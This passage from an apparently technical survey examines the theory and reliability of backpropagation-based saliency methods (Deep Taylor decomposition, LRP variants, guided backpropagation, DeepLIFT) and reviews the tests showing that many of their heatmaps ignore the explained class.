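Suppose one feature map has the values (3, 1) at two positions and the gradient (2, 0), while another has the values (0, 2) and the gradient (−1, −1). Averaging each gradient gives weights of 1 and −1, so the weighted sum is (3, −1), and setting negative values to zero gives the final map (3, 0). Multiplying each value by its own gradient before summing would give (6, −2) instead of (3, −1). Averaging discards the position-by-position detail that a layer-wise rule would pass further down, and the map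 is coarse. Guided Grad-CAM restores pixel detail by combining this map with guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass.

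## Which methods follow the Deep Taylor rationale, and whether it holds, 2017 to 2022

Researchers came to cite Deep Taylor decomposition as the theory behind LRP in general, not only the few rules first derived from it. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) call it LRP's mathematical foundation in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) present it as the method's theoretical justification in their overview, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

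The theory became a reason to trust the heatmaps. A 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues praises LRP for "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf quote this claim but doubt it, because Sixt and colleagues had already found that maps from several of these rules ignore a network's later layers, and a sound theory should have excluded such rules.

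### A criterion

A method follows the Deep Taylor rationale if its propagation rule is a first-order Taylor expansion of each unit's relevance at some root point. For an active ReLU unit, every such rule has the form given earlier,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i\, w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}\, w_{i'j}}\; R_j ,$$

where $v$ is the direction of the search for the root. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, use this formula to obtain both the $w^2$ and the z+ rule. It also works in reverse. If some direction reproduces the shares that a rule assigns, the rule is an expansion at the point where that direction leads.

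In the example network, $h_1 = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, which equals 4 at the input (2, 1). Its root points are the points where $3x_1 = 2x_2$, such as (0, 0) and (2/3, 1).

### LRP-γ

LRP-γ, which Sixt and Landgraf trace to the 2019 overview, favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. For non-negative activations, the rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma\, w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma\, w_{i'j}^+)}\; R_j ,$$

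where $w_{ij}^+$ is again the positive part of the weight. With γ = 0, this is LRP-0. As γ grows, it approaches the z+ rule. The search for the root lowers every input in proportion to its value, but lowers inputs with positive weights 1 + γ times as fast as the others.

With γ = 1, every positive weight doubles. The weights from the hidden units into logit A become 4, −1 and 2, so $h_1$ contributes 16, $h_2$ contributes −2 and the inactive $h_3$ contributes nothing. The logit of 6 splits in the ratio 16 to −2, which gives $h_1$ a relevance of 6.86 and $h_2$ a relevance of −0.86. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 12 and −2 to $h_1$, so its relevance splits into 8.23 and −1.37. They contribute −2 and 8 to $h_2$, so its relevance splits into 0.29 and −1.14. The total relevance is 8.51 for $x_1$ and −2.51 for $x_2$.

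| γ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 14 | −8 |
| 0.25 | 11.23 | −5.23 |
| 1 | 8.51 | −2.51 |
| 10 | 6.34 | −0.34 |
| Very large (z+ rule) | 6 | 0 |

LRP-γ also reduces the large messages that LRP-0 produces when contributions nearly cancel. In the earlier example, where the contributions were 5 and −4.99, setting γ = 1 changes them to 10 and −4.99, and the messages shrink from 500 and −499 to about 2 and −1. Unlike the stabiliser in LRP-ε, LRP-γ does not absorb relevance.

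### Where each method belongs

The table gives each method's root point for $h_1$ at the input (2, 1) and the percentage of the unit's relevance that goes to $x_1$.

| Method | Relation to the theory | Root point | Share of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ rule | Derived | (1.08, 1.62) | 69% |
| $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule, limits 0 and 2 | Derived | (1, 1.5) | 75% |
| z+ rule | Derived | (0.67, 1) | 100% |
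| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | Derived | (0.40, 0.60) | 120% |
| PatternAttribution | Derived, with a learned direction | Depends on the data | Depends on the data |
| LRP-α1β0, Excitation Backprop | Same shares, different origin | (0.67, 1) | 100% |
| LRP-0 | Interpreted this way later | (0, 0) | 150% |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | Interpreted this way later | (0.40, 0.20), not an exact root | 120% |
| LRP-α2β1 | Heuristic | (−0.67, −1), outside the permitted range | 200% |
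| DeepLIFT (Rescale), reference (0, 1) | Other grounds | (0.67, 1), by coincidence | 100% |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | Other grounds | None | – |

PatternAttribution uses the learned pattern as its search direction. The pattern is scaled so that the products of weights and pattern entries add up to 1, as the shares of relevance must. LRP-α1β0 and Excitation Backprop assign the same shares as the z+ rule, so any fault in how that rule divides relevance affects all three.

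LRP-0 is also older than the theory. Its root point is the origin, which, as Sixt and Landgraf note, is not a valid root in general. If $h_1$ had a bias of −1, it would be inactive at the origin, where its slope is zero, so an expansion there would assign nothing to either input. The original deep Taylor paper required biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would be a root, but as this example shows, that condition is not enough. This does not affect the z+ search, because it stops at the boundary where the unit switches off.

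LRP-ε fits the Deep Taylor rationale only if the expansion point does not have to be an exact root. For $h_1$ with ε = 1, the matching point is (0.4, 0.2), where the unit still has a value of 0.8. The stabiliser absorbs exactly this 0.8, and the linear terms account for the other 3.2.

LRP-αβ with β above zero satisfies the formula but usually not its conditions. For LRP-α2β1, the root of $h_1$ is (−0.67, −1), but a unit whose inputs come from a ReLU layer never receives negative activations. In a unit without a bias, the root has no negative coordinates only if the negative contributions amount to at least β/α of the positive ones, which is half for LRP-α2β1. They amount to a third in $h_1$ and exactly half in $h_2$, where the root is the origin, as for LRP-0. Since the z+ derivation depends on keeping roots within the permitted range, LRP-α2β1 is better described as a heuristic that conserves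 relevance than as a deep Taylor rule.

The training-free version of the theory also assumes that a unit's relevance is its activation times a *positive* constant, a condition that affects more of the methods in the table. LRP-0, LRP-γ and LRP-α2β1 all assign $h_2$ negative relevance for logit A, so the constant for $h_2$ would have to be negative. The algebra of the expansion still works, but these rules no longer fit the original account, in which relevance measures how much of an object is present.

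DeepLIFT comes close to the theory but has a different justification. Its Rescale rule divides contributions as if $v$ were the change from the reference to the actual input. With the reference (0, 1), $h_1$ switches on at a point between the reference and the input, and that point is the z+ root. $h_2$ is active at both the reference and the input, so Rescale explains its fall from 4 to 2 rather than its value of 2. Shrikumar and colleagues justified DeepLIFT by the difference from a single reference input that the user chooses. Deep Taylor decomposition instead gives each unit its own root point, which in higher layers may not correspond to any actual input. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule departs further from the theory because it can send contributions through an inactive unit such as $h_3$, which has no relevance to expand.

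Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet do not divide up a unit's relevance. Even after multiplication by the input, guided backpropagation is LRP-0 with every negative relevance deleted during the backward pass, so in the example it discards $h_2$'s relevance of −2. The deconvnet also passes a signal through $h_3$. Both were designed to show what excites a unit, which does not require a root point.

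### Layer-by-layer expansion does not escape the linear region

A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only while the gradient stays the same. Sixt and Landgraf define the linear region of an input as the set of points reachable from it without the gradient changing. Outside this region, the error of the expansion can be arbitrarily large.

Whole-network expansions have this problem because the linear regions of a deep network can be tiny. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding one layer at a time does not avoid it, because the permitted area for root points does not grow. The relevance of a hidden unit depends on every layer above it, so the slope of the relevance changes when the slope of the network changes. A layer's root points must therefore stay within the linear region of the part of the network that starts at that layer.

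LRP-γ with γ = 1 breaks this condition in the example network. The root for $h_1$, (0.4, 0.6), lies on the edge of the input's region, which is acceptable if one uses the slope from the active side. The root for $h_2$ is (1.33, 0.33), where $h_3$ has switched on and the gradient of logit A is (8, −11) instead of (7, −8).

One could reply that the training-free version expands the simpler function $R_k = a_k c_k$, with $c_k$ constant, instead of the true relevance, and that the root of $h_2$ is acceptable for this function. Sixt and Landgraf answer that no constant $c_k$ can hold for all inputs. A constant might hold within a local region, but only if the root points stay in that region, and the method does not ensure that they do.

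The problem remains even within one region. If the relevances $c_k a_k$ of a layer add up to the logit $f$, then $f = \sum_k c_k a_k$. If the $c_k$ were constant near the input, they would equal the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the activations, and the result would be gradient × input. For logit A, the derivatives are (2, −1, 1), but the z+ rule uses the factors (1.5, 0, 0), so these factors cannot be constant.

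Montavon and colleagues argued that each factor is approximately constant because it sums over many units, so a change in one unit has little effect. This is plausible for a single factor, but a wide layer has many factors, and small changes in all of them can add up to a large change in the output.

### Fixed and moving root points

The results that follow concern the full recursive expansion, without the training-free shortcut. Sixt and Landgraf considered root points that stay fixed while the input moves within its linear region. They proved that the layer-by-layer expansion then reduces to a single expansion of the whole network:

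$$R_i(x) = R_i(\tilde{x}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

If the root is the origin and has no relevance of its own, this is gradient × input, which extends the earlier proof for LRP-0. With the root (1.63, 1.42), the attributions for the example network are (2.60, 3.40), the same as those from the whole-network expansion. A fixed root for each region would need to be found only once, but the attributions would then inherit the noise of the gradient, which the layer-by-layer method was meant to avoid.

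When the root points move with the input, their movement changes the explanation. Suppose a hidden unit has the value $h = 6$, the output is $2h$, and the expansion point is $\tilde{h} = 1$. The unit's relevance is 2 × (6 − 1) = 10. The layer below uses the slope of this relevance with respect to $h$. If $\tilde{h}$ stays at 1, the slope is 2. If $\tilde{h}$ moves twice as fast as $h$, the relevance at this input is still 10 but its slope is −2, so the layer below receives the opposite sign. One can change the slopes at will by choosing how the points move, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify any explanation.

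One can see a similar freedom without moving any root. To give $x_1$ a fraction $p$ of the relevance of $h_1$, one chooses the root point

$$\tilde{x} = \left(2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p,\; 3 - 2p\right).$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the z+ rule, and $p = 1.5$ gives LRP-0. At $p = 0$ the root is (2, 3), where $x_1$ is unchanged and $x_2$ has increased until $h_1$ switches off. All the relevance then goes to $x_2$, although $x_2$ only suppresses $h_1$. For every $p$ below 1.5, the root has positive coordinates and lies on the edge of the input's linear region, so these two conditions do not rule out the reversed explanation.

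Relevance is positive for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so requiring positive relevance does not determine $p$. Requiring the nearest root would, but for $h_1$ the nearest root is the one the $w^2$ rule uses, which has no negative coordinates here. The z+ rule uses a more distant point, and Montavon and colleagues acknowledged that its search direction is "not necessarily optimal".

Sixt and Landgraf contrast Deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, which are the only values that satisfy a short list of axioms, and Deep Taylor has no comparable list. They also quote the original paper's reason for working layer by layer, which is that it divides a hard problem into easier ones, and consider it vague.

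Replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the linear regions, so root points could lie anywhere. But an accurate expansion might then need many higher-order terms. Each step down the network also differentiates a relevance that already contains a derivative, so a network with $n$ layers involves derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf point out that nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

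### The test on a three-layer network

Sixt and Landgraf then checked whether the root points of the usual rules meet the region condition in practice. Programs for these methods normally apply the finished propagation rules without calculating the roots, so they wrote a version that computed each root explicitly. Its attributions matched those of Captum, a widely used software library, to within $10^{-8}$.

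The network had three linear layers, each followed by a ReLU, with ten inputs and ten units per layer. Its weights were random and its biases zero or negative, as the original theory requires. The researchers did not train it, because they needed only one network in which the theory failed. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1 and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at its root points.

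If the theory's assumptions held, all root points would have the same gradient as the input. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.70% did. LRP-0, the $w^2$ rule and the z+ rule also fell short of 100%. The share of root points in the same region as the input could be even lower than these figures, because two points can have equal gradients while a path between them crosses other regions.

They also compared the output at each root point with the output at the original input. For γ = 1, the two were exactly the same for 13.85% of the root points. A root point is supposed to mark the absence of whatever the explanation is about, so one might expect the output there to differ. If switching off a unit doesn't change the output, it explains nothing about that output.

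The experiment disproves the claim that the rules keep their roots in the right region. It provides less evidence of how wrong the attributions are, because it compared gradients rather than heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks, which can have many more regions, to do worse, but did not measure this. Training might also raise or lower the figures.

### What remains of the theory as a guide

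In 2016, Montavon and colleagues described a more modest aim for Deep Taylor decomposition than an exact theory. They wrote that propagation rules could be chosen by maximising a measure of quality such as pixel flipping, but that nobody knew how to measure quality without bias. They proposed instead to start from an expansion that they regarded as correct for a single neuron, then extend it to restricted inputs and many layers while deviating from it as little as possible. On this view, approximations are part of the design, and the theory is a way to find reasonable rules without tuning them to a particular test.

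This is a fair defence of using the theory to devise rules, but it doesn't justify trusting a heatmap just because its rule has a root point. An even split of $h_1$'s relevance also has a root point, at (1.33, 2).

Advice on choosing rules also came to depend less on the theory. The 2015 paper chose them by the range of the inputs and used the z+ rule in every layer but the first. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the 2019 overview instead recommended combining LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ, based on properties such as how noisy a layer's gradients are and how widely relevance should spread. It also advised users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Kohlbrenner and colleagues combined the z+ rule in the convolutional layers with LRP-0 in the fully connected ones because the resulting maps changed with the class. The theory permits this combination, but it also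 permits using the z+ rule throughout, and the maps from that did not change with the class. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) also examined Deep Taylor decomposition as the foundation of LRP and concluded that LRP's explanations do not discriminate between classes.

Good test results are another possible defence. Arras and colleagues had used LRP-α1β0 to explain a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, where the relevant objects are known. The maps highlighted the right objects, and they suggested that insensitivity to later layers might mainly affect extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 maps. Asking a different question changed the maps, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the correct one hardly changed them. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so a map can locate the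 object the question is about without reflecting how those layers choose the answer.

Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory and recommended using several explanation methods and several tests in critical applications. Sixt's doctoral dissertation (2024) repeats their conclusion that Deep Taylor decomposition either leaves the explanation undetermined or reduces to gradient × input. Researchers still derive rules from it, including those for transformer attention layers in *AttnLRP* (2024).

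## Tests of whether the maps depend on the whole network, 2018 to 2025

An explanation of a classification should change if the class being explained changes, or if random numbers replace the weights in the layers that choose the class. Researchers began testing both systematically in 2018, starting with guided backpropagation.

### Guided backpropagation as partial image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, computed maps for VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat, starting from the logit of the predicted class and then from the logits of random classes. The gradient map was noisy and changed greatly from class to class. The guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps were much clearer but hardly changed.

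To find the cause, they analysed an untrained, randomly weighted network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained. The gradient and the deconvnet return random noise.

Suppose an image patch is (1, 0), and four filters respond to it: (3, 4), (3, −4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). Class A sends back the signals 1, 1, −1 and −1 to these filters, and class B sends the opposite signals.

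| Method | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (6, 0) | (8, 0) |

Researchers usually scale a map before displaying it, so the two guided maps would look identical. Both reproduce the patch. The forward mask keeps only filters that point roughly the same way as the patch, and the backward ReLU keeps only positive signals, so none of these filters is subtracted from the map. The recovery is exact here because the filters are symmetrical. Many random filters give approximately the same result.

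The deconvnet has no forward mask, so it adds up both active and inactive filters, which cancel to noise. Max-pooling changes this because the largest value in a neighbourhood usually comes from an active unit. Nie and colleagues showed that a deconvnet with max-pooling also recovers the image, though imperfectly, which might explain the texture-like artefacts in its maps.

Guided backpropagation needs more filters to recover the image when each filter covers more pixels. About a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels with three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes the whole image as input. Even with 70,000 hidden units and images of only 64 × 64 pixels, guided backpropagation recovered less than with 64 convolutional filters.

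The proof does not cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argued that trained filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the map recovers only part of the image. They also compared the incoming weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The two sets of weights had very similar distributions, so they concluded that all units in that layer send back nearly the same picture. This inference is weak, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but apply those weights to different inputs.

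Their experiments are better evidence for trained networks. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they measured the distance between the maps for two random classes. This distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. They then altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

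In another test, they loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background from the guided map. Loading the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference, although those layers make the final classification.

### The randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a general test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The test replaces trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. It either randomizes the layers cumulatively from output to input, or randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. If the map stays the same, it cannot help find faults in what the network has learned.

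If the weights into logit A in the example network change from (2, −1, 1) to (1, −3, 2), the logit falls from 6 to −2.

| Method | Original weights | New weights | Change apart from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (7, −8) | (6, −14) | Different proportions |
| Guided backpropagation | (6, −4) | (3, −2) | None |
| LRP-α1β0 | (6, 0) | (−2, 0) | Sign reversed |

The last two maps could change more with other random weights. But this case shows how a method can fail to reflect a change in the final layer that reverses the network's answer.

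Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception V3 on ImageNet, randomizing its weights in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They compared maps by the ranking of their pixels and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but according to the paper, the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change at any stage.

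The results for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The outline remains because multiplying by the input keeps blank pixels at zero even when the gradient is random. However, the ranking of the signed values lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

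In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised the false labels with more than 95% accuracy. They then compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks. This time the guided backpropagation maps changed, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, so someone could have mistaken them for valid explanations.

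The group also compared the maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model. The guided backpropagation maps looked strikingly similar to that output. To explain this, the researchers analysed a network with one convolutional filter followed by a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the filter is random.

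Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in this study's code that had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were random. The original claim also conflicts with results from Nie and colleagues, whose guided backpropagation map became blurry when only the first convolutional layer was random. The corrected finding is narrower but still serious, because the guided backpropagation map stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16's last layer.

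### A wider test of the family

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, DeepLIFT, the deconvnet and RectGrad. They used 200 validation images for each of VGG-16, ResNet-50, and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. ResNet-50 is a deeper image classifier whose residual connections add a block's input to its output.

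The first test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. For one group of methods, the SSIM was very close to 1, so the two maps were almost identical. For the rest, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. In a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, LRP-α1β0 gave practically the same map for both animals.

The researchers then repeated the randomization test from the last layer to the first. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor maps, as in the example network, so the researchers also compared each original map with the inverted new map and used the higher of the two similarities. The methods split into the same two groups. Some maps stayed almost unchanged even when convolutional layers were random.

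The third test by Sixt and colleagues showed where in the network the information disappears. It replaces the relevance at a high layer with two different sets of random numbers and passes each set down. At each layer, it measures the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. They call this *cosine similarity convergence*. With five random starts per image, they followed 1,000 backward paths in each network.

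| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP-0, DeepLIFT | No convergence |
| LRP-α5β4 | Less convergence on VGG-16, considerable convergence on ResNet-50, noisy maps |
| LRP-α2β1 | Convergence |
| PatternAttribution | Slower convergence, but still exponential |
| LRP-α1β0, PatternNet | Fastest convergence |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet, RectGrad | Convergence, for a different reason |

The similarity reached at least 0.99 except in the first two rows. The median for LRP-α1β0 was above 0.999999 even in the small network. At that level of similarity, the starting relevance has almost no influence on the map's proportions. The result for LRP-α1β0 also applies to Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop, because they use the z+ rule.

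### Why products of non-negative matrices forget where they started

The z+ rule divides a unit's relevance into fractions that are never negative. One can write the fractions for a whole layer as a matrix $Z_l$, with one column for each unit in the layer above. If $v$ is the relevance at the top, the map is

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v .$$

Sixt and colleagues prove that such a product approaches a rank-1 matrix, $\bar{c}\,\gamma^\top$, as the number of layers grows. All the columns of a rank-1 matrix are multiples of the same column $\bar{c}$. Multiplying it by $v$ gives

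$$\bar{c}\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,\bar{c},$$

where $\gamma^\top v$ is a single number. The relevance at the top can therefore change the scale or sign of the map but not its proportions. Scaling the map for display removes most of what is left.

To see this with numbers, take a layer with two units that each send 60% of their relevance to the unit below and 40% to its neighbour:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

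Suppose every layer has this matrix, and all the relevance starts at one of the two units.

| Layers passed | Start at the first unit | Start at the second unit | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.520, 0.480) | (0.480, 0.520) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

After three layers, both starts end near (0.50, 0.50). The rule conserves relevance at every step, so checking the total would reveal nothing wrong.

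The proof tracks how the columns of the product change. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a non-negative mixture of the old ones, so the new columns lie within the cone that the old ones span. Sixt and colleagues show that the widest angle between any two columns never grows, and that it shrinks to zero except in a few cases. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

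The example network illustrates the exception for right angles. Under the z+ rule, $h_1$ passes all its relevance to $x_1$ and $h_2$ passes all its relevance to $x_2$, so the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their relevance never mixes, so LRP-α1β0 gives different maps for A and B.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but its effect appears quickly. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, treating each convolution's filters as if they covered only one position. Chains of non-negative random matrices converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications their columns differed only by rounding error.

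Actual convolutions converge more slowly across an image, because a unit passes relevance only to nearby positions. Overlapping filters spread relevance between positions, whereas filters that each covered a single position would only mix it between features. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few layers of 3 × 3 filters connect most of the grid.

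Negative fractions can prevent convergence. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends 120% of its relevance to the unit directly below and −20% to that unit's neighbour, which conserves the total. After three layers, starting values of (1, 0) and (0, 1) become about (1.87, −0.87) and (−0.87, 1.87), which are further apart than at the start. LRP-α2β1 has negative fractions but still converged in the tests, and simulated chains also converged when their negative fractions were small enough.

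Sixt and colleagues offer an explanation but no proof for PatternAttribution. In almost all VGG-16 layers, the largest singular value of the learned pattern matrix was over six times the second largest. But PatternAttribution multiplies the patterns by the weights, and they found no theorem that covers this product. They also examined only one set of patterns. The rank-1 theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, the deconvnet or RectGrad, because these methods apply a ReLU to the backward signal, which makes the backward pass nonlinear. For guided backpropagation, the researchers cite the image-recovery analysis instead.

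### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT's separate multipliers for positive and negative changes mix in linear layers, as described earlier. The multiplier of an input that has risen above its reference is

$$r^{+}_{l} = W^{+\top} r^{+}_{l+1} + W^{-\top} r^{-}_{l+1},$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the multipliers for the positive and negative parts. An input that rises increases some units above it and reduces others, so it needs both terms.

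To test whether this mixing was the reason, Sixt and colleagues removed it. The positive multipliers then passed only through positive weights, and the negative ones only through negative weights. The first chain is a product of non-negative matrices. The second is a product of non-positive matrices, and the product of any two of those is non-negative. As the theory predicts, the altered DeepLIFT converged, and was among the fastest methods to do so. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed only one part of the rule. On ResNet-50, though, numerical problems spoiled the measurement in the first layers.

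LRP-0 also passes the test, since it equals gradient × input in a ReLU network and its matrices contain negative entries. Passing shows only that information from the final layers can reach the input, not that the map is accurate.

Sixt and colleagues suggest why so few people had noticed the problem. Images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet typically show one object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Users can also blame the network for a strange map, because nobody knows what the correct one would look like. In some applications the insensitivity may do little harm. For example, small local features may be enough to explain a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and the scans contain little evidence for a competing class.

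### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP to make the maps respond to the class. It computes one z+ map $R^k$ from the logit of class $k$ and another map $R^{\neg k}$ from all the other logits. It divides each map by its own sum, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative values to zero:

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{R^k}{\sum_i R^k_i} - \frac{R^{\neg k}}{\sum_i R^{\neg k}_i}\right).$$

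The subtraction removes the part that the maps share. In the two-unit chain, the maps after three layers are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). Contrastive LRP returns (0.008, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after scaling and points clearly to the first unit, even though the original maps were nearly the same.

Sixt and colleagues object that this leaves the convergence unresolved. In the example, the two maps would differ by about 0.0000001 after ten layers, which is about the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that many networks use. The contrast would then display rounding error at full brightness. Sixt and colleagues also reject Gu and colleagues' explanation that the insensitivity came from missing ReLU masks and pooling switches.

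The contrast can still be useful before the maps have converged this far. Contrastive Excitation Backprop did well in the Pointing Game, but it propagated relevance only to an intermediate layer, through fewer matrices than if it had continued to the pixels.

### Composite rules

The composite rules of Kohlbrenner and colleagues use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ, with α set to 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers. Because LRP-0 does not converge, the relevance that reaches the last convolutional layer still depends on the class.

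Sixt and colleagues tested both versions. On VGG-16, randomizing the final layers changed the composite's maps, so the composite partly fixes the problem. But the cosine similarity began to rise as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers. Relevance from the later layers could make whole regions brighter or darker but not change the details within them.

Suppose an image has two pixels showing a cat on the left and two showing a dog on the right. The convolutional layers always split a region's relevance 70 to 30 between its two pixels. If the class "cat" sends 5 units of relevance to the left region and 1 to the right, the map is (3.5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.3). If "dog" reverses these amounts, the map is (0.7, 0.3, 3.5, 1.5). The composite highlights the right animal in both cases, but because the split within each region is fixed, it cannot show that one class depends on the cat's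 ears and another on its fur.

On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image. ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions before its single fully connected layer, so the backward pass starts with the same gradient at every position. The later convolutions then mix relevance widely because the grid is only 7 × 7. Anyone applying a composite to a new architecture has to test again whether its maps change with the class.

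### What a ground-truth benchmark can detect

Arras and colleagues' test, which used questions about computer-generated scenes, became a benchmark called CLEVR-XAI. It marks the objects each question concerns, which avoids the problem of not knowing the correct map, but it scores only where the relevance falls. For a question about the colour of a cube, a map that highlights the cube counts as correct whether it explains "red" or "blue". LRP-α1β0 could therefore score well even though Sixt and Landgraf found that its maps hardly changed when the answer being explained was wrong.

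Arras and colleagues suggested that the problem might mainly affect extremely deep networks, which fits poorly with the strong convergence in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. Sixt and Landgraf took the case as an example of how hard it is to judge explanations by experiment.

### Objections to the randomization test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the result of a randomization test depends on the data. If an image contains one prominent object, a trained and a random network may give similar maps simply because most of the edges belong to that object. They therefore built images with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and left a third with random weights.

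Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of the random network. In another task, the maps concentrated on an espresso when it determined the label, while the maps of the other networks covered both parts of the picture. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that randomization tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

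This shows that guided backpropagation maps depend on what a network has learned, contrary to what the original study appeared to show, but not that they depend on the final layers. Networks trained for different tasks can have different weights in every layer, and the one trained to classify shapes may already discard the digit in its convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues found that the convolutional layers determine which parts of an image appear in the guided map. Explaining two different outputs of the same network is a separate test, on which guided backpropagation performs poorly.

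Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) noted in *Shortcomings of top-down randomization-based sanity checks for evaluations of deep neural network explanations* that randomization tests rank methods differently from pixel-deletion tests, and argued that the randomization tests may be at fault. Randomizing a network from the top leaves the activations in the layers below unchanged. If one unit in such a layer has an activation of 10 and another has 0.1, and the random weights above them are of similar size, the first unit will on average still contribute 100 times as much as the second. A correct explanation should therefore still give more weight to whatever activated the first unit, so some similarity between the maps from before and after randomization is legitimate.

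This is a good reason not to require a map to change completely. It is a weaker explanation for why LRP-α1β0 gives nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog, since that comparison changes none of the weights.

### The input-alignment account

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, looked for one explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor decomposition. Of these four methods, the image-recovery proof covers only guided backpropagation, and the rank-1 theorem covers only LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor decomposition. Zheng, Sang and Xu argue that all four increase alignment, which they define as the cosine similarity between a map and the input image.

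These methods all use what Zheng and colleagues call a *negative filtering rule*. Such a rule computes the gradient but removes some entries from the weight matrices or ReLU masks, so that the signal matches the activations of the layer below more closely. Guided backpropagation removes units with a negative backward signal, and the z+ rule removes negative weights.

Zheng and colleagues' description of the z+ rule is not exact. They ignore its denominators, treating them as one common factor that would scale the map without changing its appearance. But the denominators differ from unit to unit. In the example network, the z+ rule multiplies the signal by 4/6 at $h_1$ and by 2/4 at $h_2$. Zhang and colleagues had found that contrastive Excitation Backprop did much worse without the denominators.

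The first theorem states that, in a network with one hidden layer of many random units, a negative filtering rule returns approximately the input. It generalises the result of Nie and colleagues, who assumed normally distributed weights. The new theorem requires only that the weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction.

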